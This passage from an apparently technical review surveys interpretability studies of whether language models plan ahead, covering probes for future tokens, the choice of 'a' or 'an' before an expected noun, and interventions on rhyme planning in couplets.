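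Those figures need to be compared with a baseline. Simple counts of which tokens follow which gave 20.1 per cent accuracy two tokens ahead. The linear probes did better, so they found something the counts missed. Pal and colleagues give no such baseline for three or four tokens ahead. About 19 per cent of the tokens GPT-J wrote four places ahead were punctuation, so a probe could get some predictions right just by guessing commas and full stops.

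As with a probe, the model that decodes a transplanted hidden state may do the task itself. Here that model is GPT-J, which has learned that "York" often follows "New" and can answer correctly even when the hidden state carries little information about the upcoming text. Running the same prompts with the revealed tokens but an uninformative hidden state would show how much the hidden state contributes.

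Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and these are easier than average. Among them, the learned prompt's accuracy on the token after next rose from 26 per cent where GPT-J was less than 30 per cent confident of its next token to 95 per cent where it was more than 90 per cent confident. Accuracy on names of several tokens was slightly below average, so familiar names don't account for this.

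### Eight tokens ahead in ordinary text

Ma and Rui tested longer distances as a control for their work on rhyme. They had three models each continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, always choosing the most likely token. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of the continuations and tested them on the rest, counting a prediction as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five guesses. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens, accuracy at every layer of every model was no better than that of a baseline that used only token frequency.

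A model that always chooses its most likely token has only one possible continuation, so the passage already determined the eighth token when the probe read the hidden state. This failure therefore can't be explained by uncertainty about the future. The model either had not yet computed that token or represented it in a form that a linear probe couldn't learn to read from 1,000 examples. The result is also an average over all positions, so it could hide a few where the model looks further ahead. Ma and Rui found that an upcoming rhyme, also about eight tokens away on average, was far easier to read.

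*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used the same five-guess measure and found a similar pattern in models that were writing out their reasoning step by step. Accuracy was above 50 per cent for the next two tokens and then generally declined up to the eighth, especially on tests of factual knowledge. These figures come from the last layer, which may not be the best layer for reading later tokens. In GPT-J, only the next token was easiest to read from the last layer, while later tokens were easiest to read from the middle layers.

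How far ahead text can be read depends heavily on how constrained the text is. Kim and Lee applied the *Future Lens* method at the point where a model has to choose between "a" and "an". In late layers, the probe's top five guesses included the word after the article about 90 per cent of the time, far more often than they included the correct token at matched random positions. The probe was predicting two tokens ahead in both cases, so distance doesn't explain the difference.

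### The subject of the next paragraph

A model's hidden states could encode the topic of upcoming text without encoding its exact words. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked for such information in Llama-3.2-3B, a small instruction-tuned model. They tried to reconstruct a paragraph from the model's hidden states at the preceding blank line, which is a single token.

In one method, researchers inserted the saved hidden states into a copy of the model that had no preceding text except a blank line, then let it generate text. In the other, they used a linear map to predict a numerical summary of the upcoming paragraph from the hidden states, and a separate decoder turned that summary into text. For comparison, they gave the model only the first few tokens of the real paragraph and let it write the rest.

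Each reconstruction received a score for how close it came to the original in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. The linear map scored 0.55 and the transplant 0.43. The model scored 0.50 when it had the first five tokens of the paragraph and 0.20 when it had none. With all the earlier text, it scored 0.82.

The reconstructions matched the subject more often than the details. According to a language model that graded them, 76 per cent of the linear map's paragraphs were at least in a related field, but only 3 per cent shared details with some supporting facts. The transplants met the second standard in 15 per cent of cases, close to the 17 per cent that the model being studied reached when given five real tokens.

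These comparisons probably overstate the lookahead. The original prompts specified a title and list of topics, which largely determined each paragraph's subject before the model began to write. The model that received five tokens was not given these prompts. A method that recovered only the document's general subject, and nothing specific to the next paragraph, would therefore still have compared well. Comparing each reconstruction with other paragraphs from the same document would test for this.

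Pochinkov and colleagues partly answered the objection with a smaller experiment. They had Gemma-2-9B write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture, and transplanted hidden states from the tokens around the paragraph break. Over 20 pairs, the resulting text had an average similarity to the second topic of 0.12 for states from before the break, 0.48 for states at the break and 0.65 for states after it. The state at the break is therefore specific to the coming paragraph.

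Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the model is fairly short-sighted and forms its plan for a paragraph only when it reaches the break. But the low score before the break is weak evidence for this. A model that receives a state from the middle of a sentence will tend to finish that sentence and paragraph, so the method could easily miss a topic the model had stored for later. Breadcrumbs would also produce the high score at the break, because the first word of a paragraph depends on what the paragraph is about.

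The same linear method did worse on whole documents. Pochinkov and colleagues tried to predict an outline of the answer from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. The predicted outlines often matched the subject of the real answer, but only 24 per cent shared even basic details with that answer.

### Properties of a whole answer

Dong and colleagues also read from the end of the prompt, but they looked for single properties of the answer. They chose six:

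- the length of the answer, and the number of steps in a solution to a mathematics problem
- the animal that a story would introduce, and the option that the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether an answer to a hard question would be correct, and whether the model would take the right side on a factual claim

The study tested four instruction-tuned models of seven or eight billion parameters and the base version of each. Its probes were small networks with one hidden layer, so they could detect patterns that a linear probe would miss. All six properties were readable to some degree. The probes read the animal, the chosen option and the two kinds of correctness well from the base models, which suggests that training on text prediction alone can produce this information. Length and number of steps were much easier to read from the tuned models.

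Dong and colleagues also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, in case the probes had learned quirks of a single dataset. The probes became less accurate but still beat random guessing, so quirks are an unlikely explanation. The probes could still be using clues in the prompts that hold across datasets. For example, a complicated problem is likely to need many steps, and a story that opens beside a pond is more likely to introduce a frog than a camel.

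*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested for such clues by comparing a probe on hidden states with methods that saw only the text. The study used models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times. Each method predicted whether an answer would be correct from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the answer, and the study kept only answers that had not yet reached a conclusion. Scores give the chance that a method ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing. The probe scored 0.758, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.641. A language model fine-tuned to read the same text did better than the simple classifier, and the study concludes that hidden states do not outperform every text-only method when the answers are to different questions. The hidden states still contained information about which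 of two answers to the *same* question was right, which the difficulty of the question cannot explain.

A story event is larger than a single word and smaller than a whole answer. Jung and colleagues trained probes to predict the types of upcoming events. The probes beat base rates up to five events ahead in OLMo and up to nine in Gemma, but only 5 to 12 stories were left in the test at the longest distances. The probes reliably outperformed readers of the text only for the next event.

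Probes can recover exact words only a few tokens ahead, but can recover broad properties across whole paragraphs and answers. A good reader would also predict a text's subject further ahead than its exact words, because thousands of different sentences can share a subject. How far ahead a probe succeeds therefore depends on how predictable its target is, as well as on how far ahead the network has computed anything.

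### Whether the model uses what the probes read

Hanna and Ameisen dispute that Dong and colleagues found planning, because patching in hidden states from the end of another story's prompt changed which animal appeared later in the story in fewer than 30 per cent of cases. Two of their own observations weaken this objection somewhat. Llama-3-8B, the only model that both studies tested, responded more to the patching than the other models did. Patching one position would also have little effect if several features at different positions jointly determine the animal.

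Dong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their paper had already left open whether the representations influence what the model writes. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since they count a model as planning its response whenever a probe predicts a property of that response well enough. Pochinkov and colleagues use a similar test but warn that a complex probe may infer a plan that isn't there. A causal experiment could not refute a claim defined this way and could only show that it is weaker than the word "planning" suggests.

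Dong and colleagues also probed for the animal at regular intervals while the model was writing. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. This pattern leaves it unclear whether the model uses the information the probe detects. The dip could occur because the model had no fixed choice of animal, or because it had stored its choice at an early position and only looked it up when needed.

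The patching result has a similar ambiguity, since the model may hold the same information at positions that were not patched. Patching more positions would not resolve this, because replacing all of them amounts to giving the model a different prompt. Resolving the ambiguity would take an intervention that changes only the representation of the animal, wherever it occurs in the story.

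## Does a model pick "an" because it already expects "accountant"?

To predict an article accurately, a model may have to add up the probabilities of several nouns. Suppose that after "Someone who handles financial records is", the next noun is "accountant" with probability 0.6, "bookkeeper" with 0.3 and "auditor" with 0.1. "Accountant" and "auditor" take "an", so an accurate predictor should give "an" a probability of 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. It can do this without settling on one noun, but it has to take into account which nouns are likely.

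Weighing the possible nouns immediately improves the prediction of the article, so it needs no pre-caching. A model that always gave "an" a probability of about one in five, the share of professions that take it, would have an average loss of 1.19 nats on this article, compared with 0.61 for a model with the right probabilities.

A model could also reach 0.7 without representing any noun, if it has learned that "an" often follows sentences about financial records. The output would be the same, so researchers have to change the model's representation of the noun and see whether the article changes too.

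### Early tests on GPT-3 and GPT-2

The idea of using articles as a test came up in the comments on *Steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models*, a LessWrong post from late 2022. The pseudonymous writer gwern gave GPT-3 a description of a fierce orange predator from India, ending "The animal in the cage is". GPT-3 was more likely to continue with "a", as "tiger" requires, than with "an". When gwern forced it to continue from "an", it wrote "Indian tiger".

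Given a description of a clever orange ape from Indonesia, GPT-3 split 55 to 45 between "a" and "an", but wrote "orangutan" after either. Gwern attributed the split to people's disagreement about the article, noting that "a orangutan" appears even in respectable publications. The article can therefore be uncertain even when the noun is settled.

Gwern also noted that the two descriptions differed in many words, any of which might have favoured one article. A better test would change a single artificial token that determined whether the last word began with a vowel. One of the post's authors raised a different objection, that inferring "orangutan" only helped GPT-3 predict "an". This objection matters for whether such foresight amounts to a goal.

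Another forum post, *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, studied a smaller model, GPT-2 Large, and identified a single neuron that was crucial for predicting "an". It was surprisingly hard to find a prompt on which GPT-2 would choose "an", and even the large version gave the word too little probability. The post suggests that small models fall back on "a" because it is more common. The neuron helps produce the article, which is the last step of the process, so finding it doesn't show whether an expected noun activated it.

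### Three agreement tasks

Hanna and Ameisen tested the whole process in Qwen-3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote prompts that lead to a particular content word, preceded by a function word that must agree with it. The article task has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 require "an". The verb task has 360 small subtraction problems about animals, and the Spanish task has 411 descriptions of objects.

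They measured recall, the share of cases requiring a given form in which the model chose that form. Every model did well on the commoner forms "a" and "are", so the rarer forms are more informative:

| Task | Example and correct continuation | Recall of the rarer form |
|---|---|---|
| *a* or *an* | "Someone who handles financial records is" → "an accountant" | "an": zero at 0.6B and 1.7B, intermediate at 4B and 8B, above 0.8 at 14B |
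| *is* or *are* | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" → "is 1" | "is": failure at 0.6B and 1.7B, just below chance at 4B, perfect from 8B |
| *el* or *la* | "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" → "el pulpo" | "la": rises with size but never exceeds 0.6 |

The small models could answer the questions once the function word was in place. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, accuracy on the intended noun was generally above 60 per cent. When they supplied the wrong verb, the small models still got nearly every subtraction right, producing sentences such as "there are 1 dog". The models apparently failed to choose the right function word because they could not find the answer early enough, or use it well enough.

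The base models kept their slight lead on "an" at every size from 1.7 billion parameters up, so next-token training is enough to produce the behaviour. They fell behind on "is" even though they could do the arithmetic. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the training data, because the article task resembles ordinary text while instruction tuning puts more weight on mathematics.

### Removing and amplifying the noun

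To see how the tuned models chose an article, Hanna and Ameisen traced feature circuits at the last word of the prompt, before the article appeared. In the accountant example, the 14-billion-parameter model had active features for "accountant". These fed features that raised the probability of "an". The "accountant" features seem simply to represent the word, and they also respond to it where no planning is needed.

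The researchers then selected such features automatically for every prompt. They included a feature if it raised the probability of the expected noun (or its beginning), or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. They set these features to zero on prompts where the model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five on prompts where it had not.

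As expected, zeroing the features lowered the probability of "an", and amplifying them raised it sharply, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models that often got the article wrong. Removing randomly chosen features occasionally did harm, but amplifying them did not help.

The number of active features helps explain the effect of model size. The two smallest models seldom had active features for the coming noun. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had many when they correctly chose "an" and far fewer when they missed it, while the largest model had many in both cases. The mid-sized models seem to have the connection from noun to article but often fail to activate the noun's features strongly enough, which would explain why amplifying them corrects the models' errors.

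Neither intervention had much effect when the correct article was "a", probably because "a" is the default, which a model uses unless it has evidence for "an". A model that writes "a bookkeeper" may have used "a" only because it did not expect any noun beginning with a vowel sound strongly enough to override the default. The evidence that a particular noun determines the article is therefore good for "an" but weak for "a".

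Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation for these results, that the output direction of the "accountant" feature happens to resemble that of the token "an", so amplifying the feature directly raises the token's probability. They repeated the interventions with all the model's other features frozen, leaving only the direct effect. Zeroing the noun features then did less harm, and amplifying them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the influence must therefore pass through intermediate features, such as those that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen also amplified the noun features while the models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the noun, but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it.

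The feature-level results for the Spanish task were also weak. Few features for the coming noun were active, and changing them had little effect. The active ones responded to the noun in English, which has no grammatical gender and so doesn't help the model choose between "el" and "la". Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 is not very good at Spanish.

Chinese, which Qwen-3 handles well, gave better results. A Chinese noun after a number needs a measure word that suits it, like "head" in "four head of cattle". The researchers replaced the features for one expected noun with those for another and checked whether the measure word changed to match. It did in about 20 per cent of cases in the smallest model and 52 per cent in the best one. The direct effect alone accounted for about half of this, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. The test used only ten sentences.

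### From the sound of a noun to its article

Kim and Lee intervened on the sound of the expected noun without changing the noun itself. They first found a direction in the models' token vectors that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from other words. The direction follows sound more than spelling. In Llama-3.2-3B, it correctly classified all 41 test words whose first letter is misleading, such as "hour" and "university".

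To find the corresponding direction at the earlier position, where the model chooses the article, they then ran a version of the *Future Lens* map in reverse. They set the hidden state's component along this direction to its average for sentences with the other article. At the best layer, this switched the model's choice of article in 84 to 90 per cent of cases in three small models and in 86 per cent in Llama-3.3-70B.

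In the 70-billion-parameter model, changing "an" to "a" worked 92.5 per cent of the time and changing "a" to "an" worked 79.7 per cent of the time, as one would expect if "a" is the default. The effect appeared only in the last layers, later than the forecast of the noun. A direction that close to the output might promote an article directly, so a control that freezes later computation, like Hanna and Ameisen's, would make the result more convincing.

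The method also worked in models built for French and Italian, which shows that the mechanism is not limited to English. It reversed the choice between "le" or "la" and "l'" in 75 per cent of French cases, and between "un" and "uno" in 66 per cent of Italian ones. These results don't contradict the failure in Spanish, because the French and Italian choices depend on how the next word begins, whereas the choice between "el" and "la" depends mainly on gender.

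Neither study tests whether a model weighs several possible nouns, as in the opening example. Hanna and Ameisen wrote prompts with one obvious answer, and Kim and Lee kept only sentences in which the article and the following word were both the model's first choice. The experiments show that an expected noun can determine the article, but not that a model accurately adds up the probabilities of competing nouns.

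### Changing the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested far more models, 23 with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, including both base and tuned versions. They used questions with short answers such as "an elephant" or "a whale". To steer a model from one noun in a pair to the other, they used the same method as for rhymes, adding the average difference in hidden states at a single token near the end of the question. Steering usually worked best at the last word of the question, though in some models, mostly from the Llama and Qwen families, it worked best at the question mark.

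In every model, steering made the target noun more common and shifted the proportions of "a" and "an" toward the article that fits it. Steering worked fairly well on questions that suited either noun, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" On questions that clearly called for the other noun, the target appeared much less often than it did in answers to questions that called for it. Maar and colleagues think the model spreads information about the answer over several positions and layers, so changing one token replaces only part of it.

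The steering vector might encode the article as well as the noun. Questions about elephants lead to "an" as reliably as they lead to "elephant", so the average difference could include a separate signal for "an". Steering would then change the article first, and the new article would make a matching noun more likely.

Maar and colleagues tested this possibility in a smaller experiment on Gemma3-27B. They asked questions such as how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, and began the answer with "Now there". On that question, steering towards "1" made the model write "is" in 93 per cent of cases and "1" in 58 per cent. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never went on to write "1", so the change of verb cannot explain the change of number.

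Steering worked unusually well on that question. Across all the questions whose answer was 3, it produced "is" only 9.4 per cent of the time and "1" 9.0 per cent. Where the answer was 1, it changed the verb to "are" in 52.8 per cent of cases but never changed the number to 3. In that direction, the vector seems to have carried enough information to change the verb but not the number. The control may also give different results in other models, since the larger Qwen-3 models did tend to write "1" after a wrongly supplied "is".

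### Is "an accountant" one stored phrase?

The noun comes right after the article in all these English examples, which suggests a more modest explanation. A model might treat "an accountant" as a single word that takes two tokens. Choosing "an" would then involve no more planning than writing the first half of a word.

Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same mechanism appears in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where a stored phrase is a much less plausible explanation. The model has to work out the number, and changing the features for that number changes the probability of "is". This reply is good but not decisive, because "there is 1" is also a common sequence, and the number features had a somewhat stronger direct effect on the verb than the noun features had on the article.

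Kim and Lee provide independent evidence using artificial nouns. They generated 500 token vectors that were statistically similar to those of real nouns but not close to any particular one. They put each in a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …" and had the models translate it into English. Changing only the vector component for the initial sound moved the models from "a" to "an". The training data contained no phrases with these tokens, so the models must have applied a general rule. But the prompt already contained the artificial noun, so the experiment tests whether models can choose an article to fit a noun, not whether they can forecast the noun.

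The mistakes in the Qwen-3 experiments also count against the idea that the models stored "an accountant" as a phrase. Given the wrong article, the best models still wrote the intended noun 30 to 40 per cent of the time, producing combinations such as "a accountant". A model that had stored the noun only as the second half of "an accountant" would be unlikely to write it after "a". The stored-phrase objection largely does not apply to the rhyming couplets that Hanna and Ameisen, and Maar and colleagues, also studied, because several words separate the point where a model could choose the rhyme from the rhyme itself.

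## Does a model choose its rhyme before it writes the line?

To finish a rhyming couplet, a model could choose the rhyming word first and then write a line that leads up to it. It could also write most of the line without choosing a rhyme, look back near the end at the word it has to rhyme with, and pick a word that fits. Both methods can produce good couplets, so researchers have had to intervene inside models to find out which one a model uses. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because they intervened at different tokens and used different tests of whether a line leads up to its rhyme.

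### Carrot, habit and rabbit

The dispute began with a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace how the model arrived at "rabbit", they used a cross-layer transcoder, which covers all the layers together and in this case had 30 million features.

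An important part of the computation took place at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, combining sound and meaning only when it reached the last word. Features at "it" activated features for similar sounds, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features at the line break later raised the probability of "rabbit".

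To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for both candidates and added a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. They intervened at one token at a time, and the final word changed only when that token was the line break.

The candidates also influenced the words before the rhyme. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which led the model to write "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning, since the same representation affects the final word and the words before it.

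Lindsey and colleagues then added the "rabbit" and "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems. In 70 per cent of cases, the model ended its line with the corresponding word. After a first line ending in "gentle light", for example, adding the "green" feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line no longer rhymes, but it leads naturally to its last word. One example listed as a success ends in "a timid hare", so the "rabbit" feature may sometimes have conveyed the animal rather than the exact word.

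The 70 per cent figure measures how often an added word controlled the line, not how often Haiku plans one. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, they could not tell whether their transcoder had missed the features or the model had not planned. Adding "green" might also make the model write about green things, so a meadow could appear in the line even if the model was not planning to end it with "green".

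Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence because the model had produced that representation itself. But the result comes from one couplet in a study that presents its examples as selected successes, so it shows that Haiku can plan a line, but not how often it does.

### Three places to intervene

Later studies used models whose weights anyone can download. They changed hidden states at three different positions, and a change of rhyme means something different at each:

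| Where researchers change the hidden state | What a change of rhyme shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The last word of the first line | The model uses the sound of that word | Whether it does so before or after writing most of the second line |
| The line break | The model can take the rhyme from the line break | When it does so |
| The last token before the rhyme | This state affects the next word | Whether the model had a rhyme any earlier |

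The last word of the first line determines the rhyme whether a model plans or improvises. If an experimenter changes that word's sound from "-ick" to "-ain", even a model that looks back at it only on reaching the end of the second line will rhyme with "-ain". The line break is more informative because it has no sound of its own. If the model normally takes the rhyme from there, it must first have moved the rhyme information to that token.

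### Which models use the line break?

Maar and colleagues had Claude models write 1,050 first lines, 105 for each of ten rhymes such as "-ight" and "-ing". They used 85 lines per rhyme to compute steering vectors and tested the vectors on the other 20. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B.

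A sparse autoencoder feature hints at what happens at the line break in Gemma 2 9B. It responds to words that rhyme with "night" and to the line break after a first line ending in such a word. It does not respond to the line break after the second line, where no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the rhyming words but not especially to the line break, and steering that model at the line break doesn't work either.

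Ma and Rui reached nearly the same conclusion about the line break by activation patching. They wrote five pairs of prompts in which the first line ended in one of two words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear". They then replaced the hidden state in one prompt with the state from the other and sampled 20 continuations per pair. The table gives the percentage that took the other prompt's rhyme when they replaced the state at every layer:

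| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Using near-synonyms makes this a careful test, because the replacement changes the sound of the ending much more than the subject of the line. Replacing the state with zeros, or with a state from an unrelated sentence, almost never produced the other rhyme.

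Replacing activations one layer at a time showed how Gemma-3-27B differs. In the early layers, replacing the activations at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme. Around layer 30 this stopped working, and replacing those at the line break began to work, with a peak success rate of 63 per cent at layer 33. By then the model had copied the rhyme information to the line break, and later computation used the copy.

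Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 copy most of the rhyme information to the line break. Ma and Rui changed only the last word of the first line, recorded each head's output at the line break, and inserted the recorded outputs into a run with the original word. When they replaced the outputs of all five heads, the model produced a rhyme for the changed word 57 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole state at the most effective layer. Replacing the outputs of random sets of heads had no effect.

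These percentages are uncertain because they come from only five prompt pairs. At layer 33, success ranged from 40 per cent on one pair to 90 per cent on another. But the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is much too large to be explained by that uncertainty.

Gemma-3-27B can get the rhyme either from the last word of the first line or from the copy at the line break. Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens from attending to the word, the line break, or both. The model still rhymed well when it could attend to either one, and did badly only when both were blocked. Its second lines led up to their rhymes best when it could attend to both.

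### A replication that found a different token

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, first reported that the Haiku result held in two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. One prompt for Gemma was a four-line poem whose third line ends in "about" and whose last line stops before the rhyme, at "And found a hidden passage". At each token in turn, Jacopin suppressed features for "-out" words and added one for "around". The probability of "around" rose to 0.457 when the change was made at one particular token, and stayed near 0.00000005 when it was made at any other.

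Only one token mattered in both cases, but in Haiku it was the line break, while in the small models it was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme. Jacopin noted this difference in a correction added in July 2026, which also states that the line break has no causal effect in the small models. An effect at the last token does not require a plan, because the rhyme is the next word.

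In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) then examined four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters in more detail. In 25 of 30 trials, adding a random feature also had its clearest effect at the final token, where it raised the probability of the word that feature promotes. Random features had a much smaller effect than rhyme features in the two models where rhyme features worked well, but the effect peaked at the same token. A peak at the final token therefore mainly shows where an added vector can most easily influence the next word.

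These prompts left the models nothing to plan, so Jacopin also gave them a whole line to write. The prompt ended at the line break before the fourth line, where Jacopin applied the intervention. Gemma 2 2B began 703 of 720 lines with the added word, "around". A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about". The intervention strongly affected the next word but had no lasting effect on the rhyme.

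Among lines that did not contain "around", the number ending in the new rhyme fell from 17 to 0. The total number of lines ending in the new rhyme rose from 21 to 38, which on its own would look like weak evidence of planning, but that total included lines that repeated "around" at the end.

Haiku responded very differently to a similar intervention, writing a line that led up to "green" and ended with it. The choice of features may explain part of the difference. Lindsey and colleagues found their features by tracing back from a rhyme that the model had written. Jacopin searched for features that directly promote rhyming words, and adding these may just make a model write the word at once.

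Jacopin therefore ran another test that needed no features. Two poems differed only in the last word of the third line. Jacopin replaced the whole hidden state at one poem's line break with the state from the other poem, at every layer, and had Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could be due to chance. The test could have detected a rate of 1.4 per cent.

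The hidden states at the two line breaks differed, so they contained some information about the ending. The model did not use this information for the rhyme, as Ma and Rui also found in most of their models. Jacopin treats the result as a limit on where the Haiku finding applies, not as a refutation of it.

Jacopin first concluded that only transcoder features could reveal rhyme planning, because six other methods failed in Gemma 2 2B. A later correction limits the claim to the six methods tested. One of them closely resembled the steering that Maar and colleagues used to change rhymes in every model they tested. The position of the intervention probably also explains these different results. Jacopin added the vectors at the end of the prompt, while Maar and colleagues usually added theirs at the last word of the first line. Jacopin also required a particular word to become the most likely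 one, whereas Maar and colleagues accepted any word with the new rhyme.

### Looking back late

Hanna and Ameisen found a mechanism for improvisation in the larger Qwen-3 models. They gave the models the first lines of 985 couplets to complete and traced feature circuits for up to 100 successful rhymes per model. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent if a matching vowel counts as a rhyme.

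Given "Fury burns where calm once stayed", this model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of planning when it began the line. About halfway through, features that represent nearing the end of a line of verse became active. They directed attention back to the end of the first line, which brought features for the sound of "stayed" to the current position. These features raised the probability of "laid".

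Interventions support this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for an approaching line end, every model above 0.6 billion parameters rhymed less than 20 per cent of the couplets it had originally rhymed. Amplifying the same features early in the line made those models rhyme more than two tokens too soon. Sometimes they rhymed repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

Looking back in this way is not planning, because the sound of "stayed" is information about text the model has already processed. The model retrieves it when producing a rhyme, much as it might retrieve the subject of a sentence when producing a verb.

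If a model uses the first line only when the rhyme is due, that would explain why changing the line's last word changes the rhyme in so many models. It would also explain a result that Hanna and Ameisen classify as forward planning. They suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and amplified those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The largest models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases. This result meets Hanna and Ameisen's first condition, because a representation in the first line causes a later rhyme, but the condition would also be met if the model used that representation only when the rhyme was due.

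Even Gemma-3-27B's use of the line break is compatible with a late look back, because the model could read the copy of the rhyme information there as late as it could read the rhyme word itself. Ma and Rui scored only the rhyme, and their prompts already contained the first three words of the second line. Their experiment shows where this model keeps the rhyme information, but not when that information starts to affect what it writes.

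A model that looks back only when the rhyme is due could not change the earlier words in the line to prepare for a new rhyme. The disagreement about backward planning is therefore mostly about how to detect such changes.

### Do the earlier words lead up to the rhyme?

In a regeneration test, Maar and colleagues took a second line that a model had written, removed its last word and the whole first line, and had the model finish the second line again. If the model still tended to choose a word with the original rhyme, the remaining words must have led towards that rhyme.

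All 23 models passed, producing the original rhyme more often than chance. The researchers estimated chance from how often the other rhymes appeared. When they steered a model towards a new rhyme and repeated the test on the resulting lines, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the original had without steering.

The steered comparison matters because a line's subject alone can lead to a rhyme. A first line about a bird's wing can lead to a second line about singing, even if the model wasn't preparing to rhyme "wing" with "sing". Steering changes which rhyme the second line leads to while keeping the first line the same.

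It may not remove the problem completely, because lines that end in "night" or "light" are likely to share a subject as well as a sound, and the steering vector could carry some of both. Ma and Rui's pairs of near-synonyms largely avoid this, so using them in a regeneration test would give stronger evidence.

Hanna and Ameisen used a different test on Qwen-3 and got a different answer. They also removed the last word from second lines written with and without steering, but they kept the first line and steered the model towards the new rhyme again while it supplied the missing word. If the steered lines had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often when completing them than when completing the unsteered lines. It produced the rhyme about equally often in both cases.

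They also had the models finish the steered lines without steering. The models returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60 per cent of cases, so the wording of the steered lines evidently did not force them to use the new one.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the regeneration test, the model can use only the wording of the second line, so even a slight preference for one rhyme can show up. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model can also use the first line, which may be enough to find a rhyme for almost any wording of the second. A slight preference would then make no measurable difference. Qwen-3 may therefore write lines that favor particular rhymes without needing to do so in order to rhyme. This is consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's conclusion, which is only that *strong* backward planning is lacking.

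Differences in steering may also have contributed. Hanna and Ameisen selected individual sound features with a rule that missed some relevant ones, which could have left part of the original rhyme in place. Maar and colleagues instead added the average difference between whole hidden states.

The regeneration test does not show how early the preparation began. A line ending "in the dead of night" could pass even if the model began preparing for "night" just before writing "in". To look for earlier effects, Maar and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities at each point in a second line, with and without steering. In one example from Gemma-3-27B, steering from "-ee" to "-ight" changed the most likely next token after the first word, "Now", from "it" to "all". The probabilities as a whole shifted only slightly at that point and more strongly later in the line.

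Researchers examined the mechanism most closely in Gemma 2 9B. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When they steered it towards an "-ain" rhyme at the line break, it favoured "sun and rain" after "enduring". The new rhyme affected the choice of "sun", two words before "rain".

Two attention heads were responsible for most of this effect. The researchers ran the model without steering but replaced these heads' outputs with those from a steered run. In four couplets, this recovered between 59 and 93 per cent of the change in preference between the two continuations. Throughout the second line, the heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but they usually have little influence until near the end of the second line.

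Gemma 2 9B therefore looks back for its rhyme early enough to choose a phrase that leads to it, so looking back and backward planning can be parts of the same process. These four couplets may not be typical, however, because the researchers analysed positions where steering had a large effect in the middle of the line.

Hanna and Ameisen found signs of similar short-range planning in a small minority of Qwen-3 couplets. In one, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". They amplified such features while the models continued children's stories. The larger models more often added suitable phrases, such as "had a recurring dream" when the target was "dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 per cent of outputs contained the target word, adapted the wording to it and stayed coherent.

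The evidence from Haiku goes further, because Haiku's candidates were particular words and suppressing "rabbit" changed the line from the fourth word on. Maar and colleagues tested two Gemma models for similarly specific plans by trying to switch them between "light" and "night". These words rhyme, so a representation of the sound alone could not distinguish them. Steering changed the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, less than it did for whole rhyme families. The Gemma models seem to prepare mainly for a sound and less for an exact word.

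A last-moment look back therefore explains the rhyme changes researchers produced at the end of the first line, and could explain those at the line break. It does not explain the regeneration results or the changes of wording in Gemma 2 9B and Haiku.

### The effects of size and tuning

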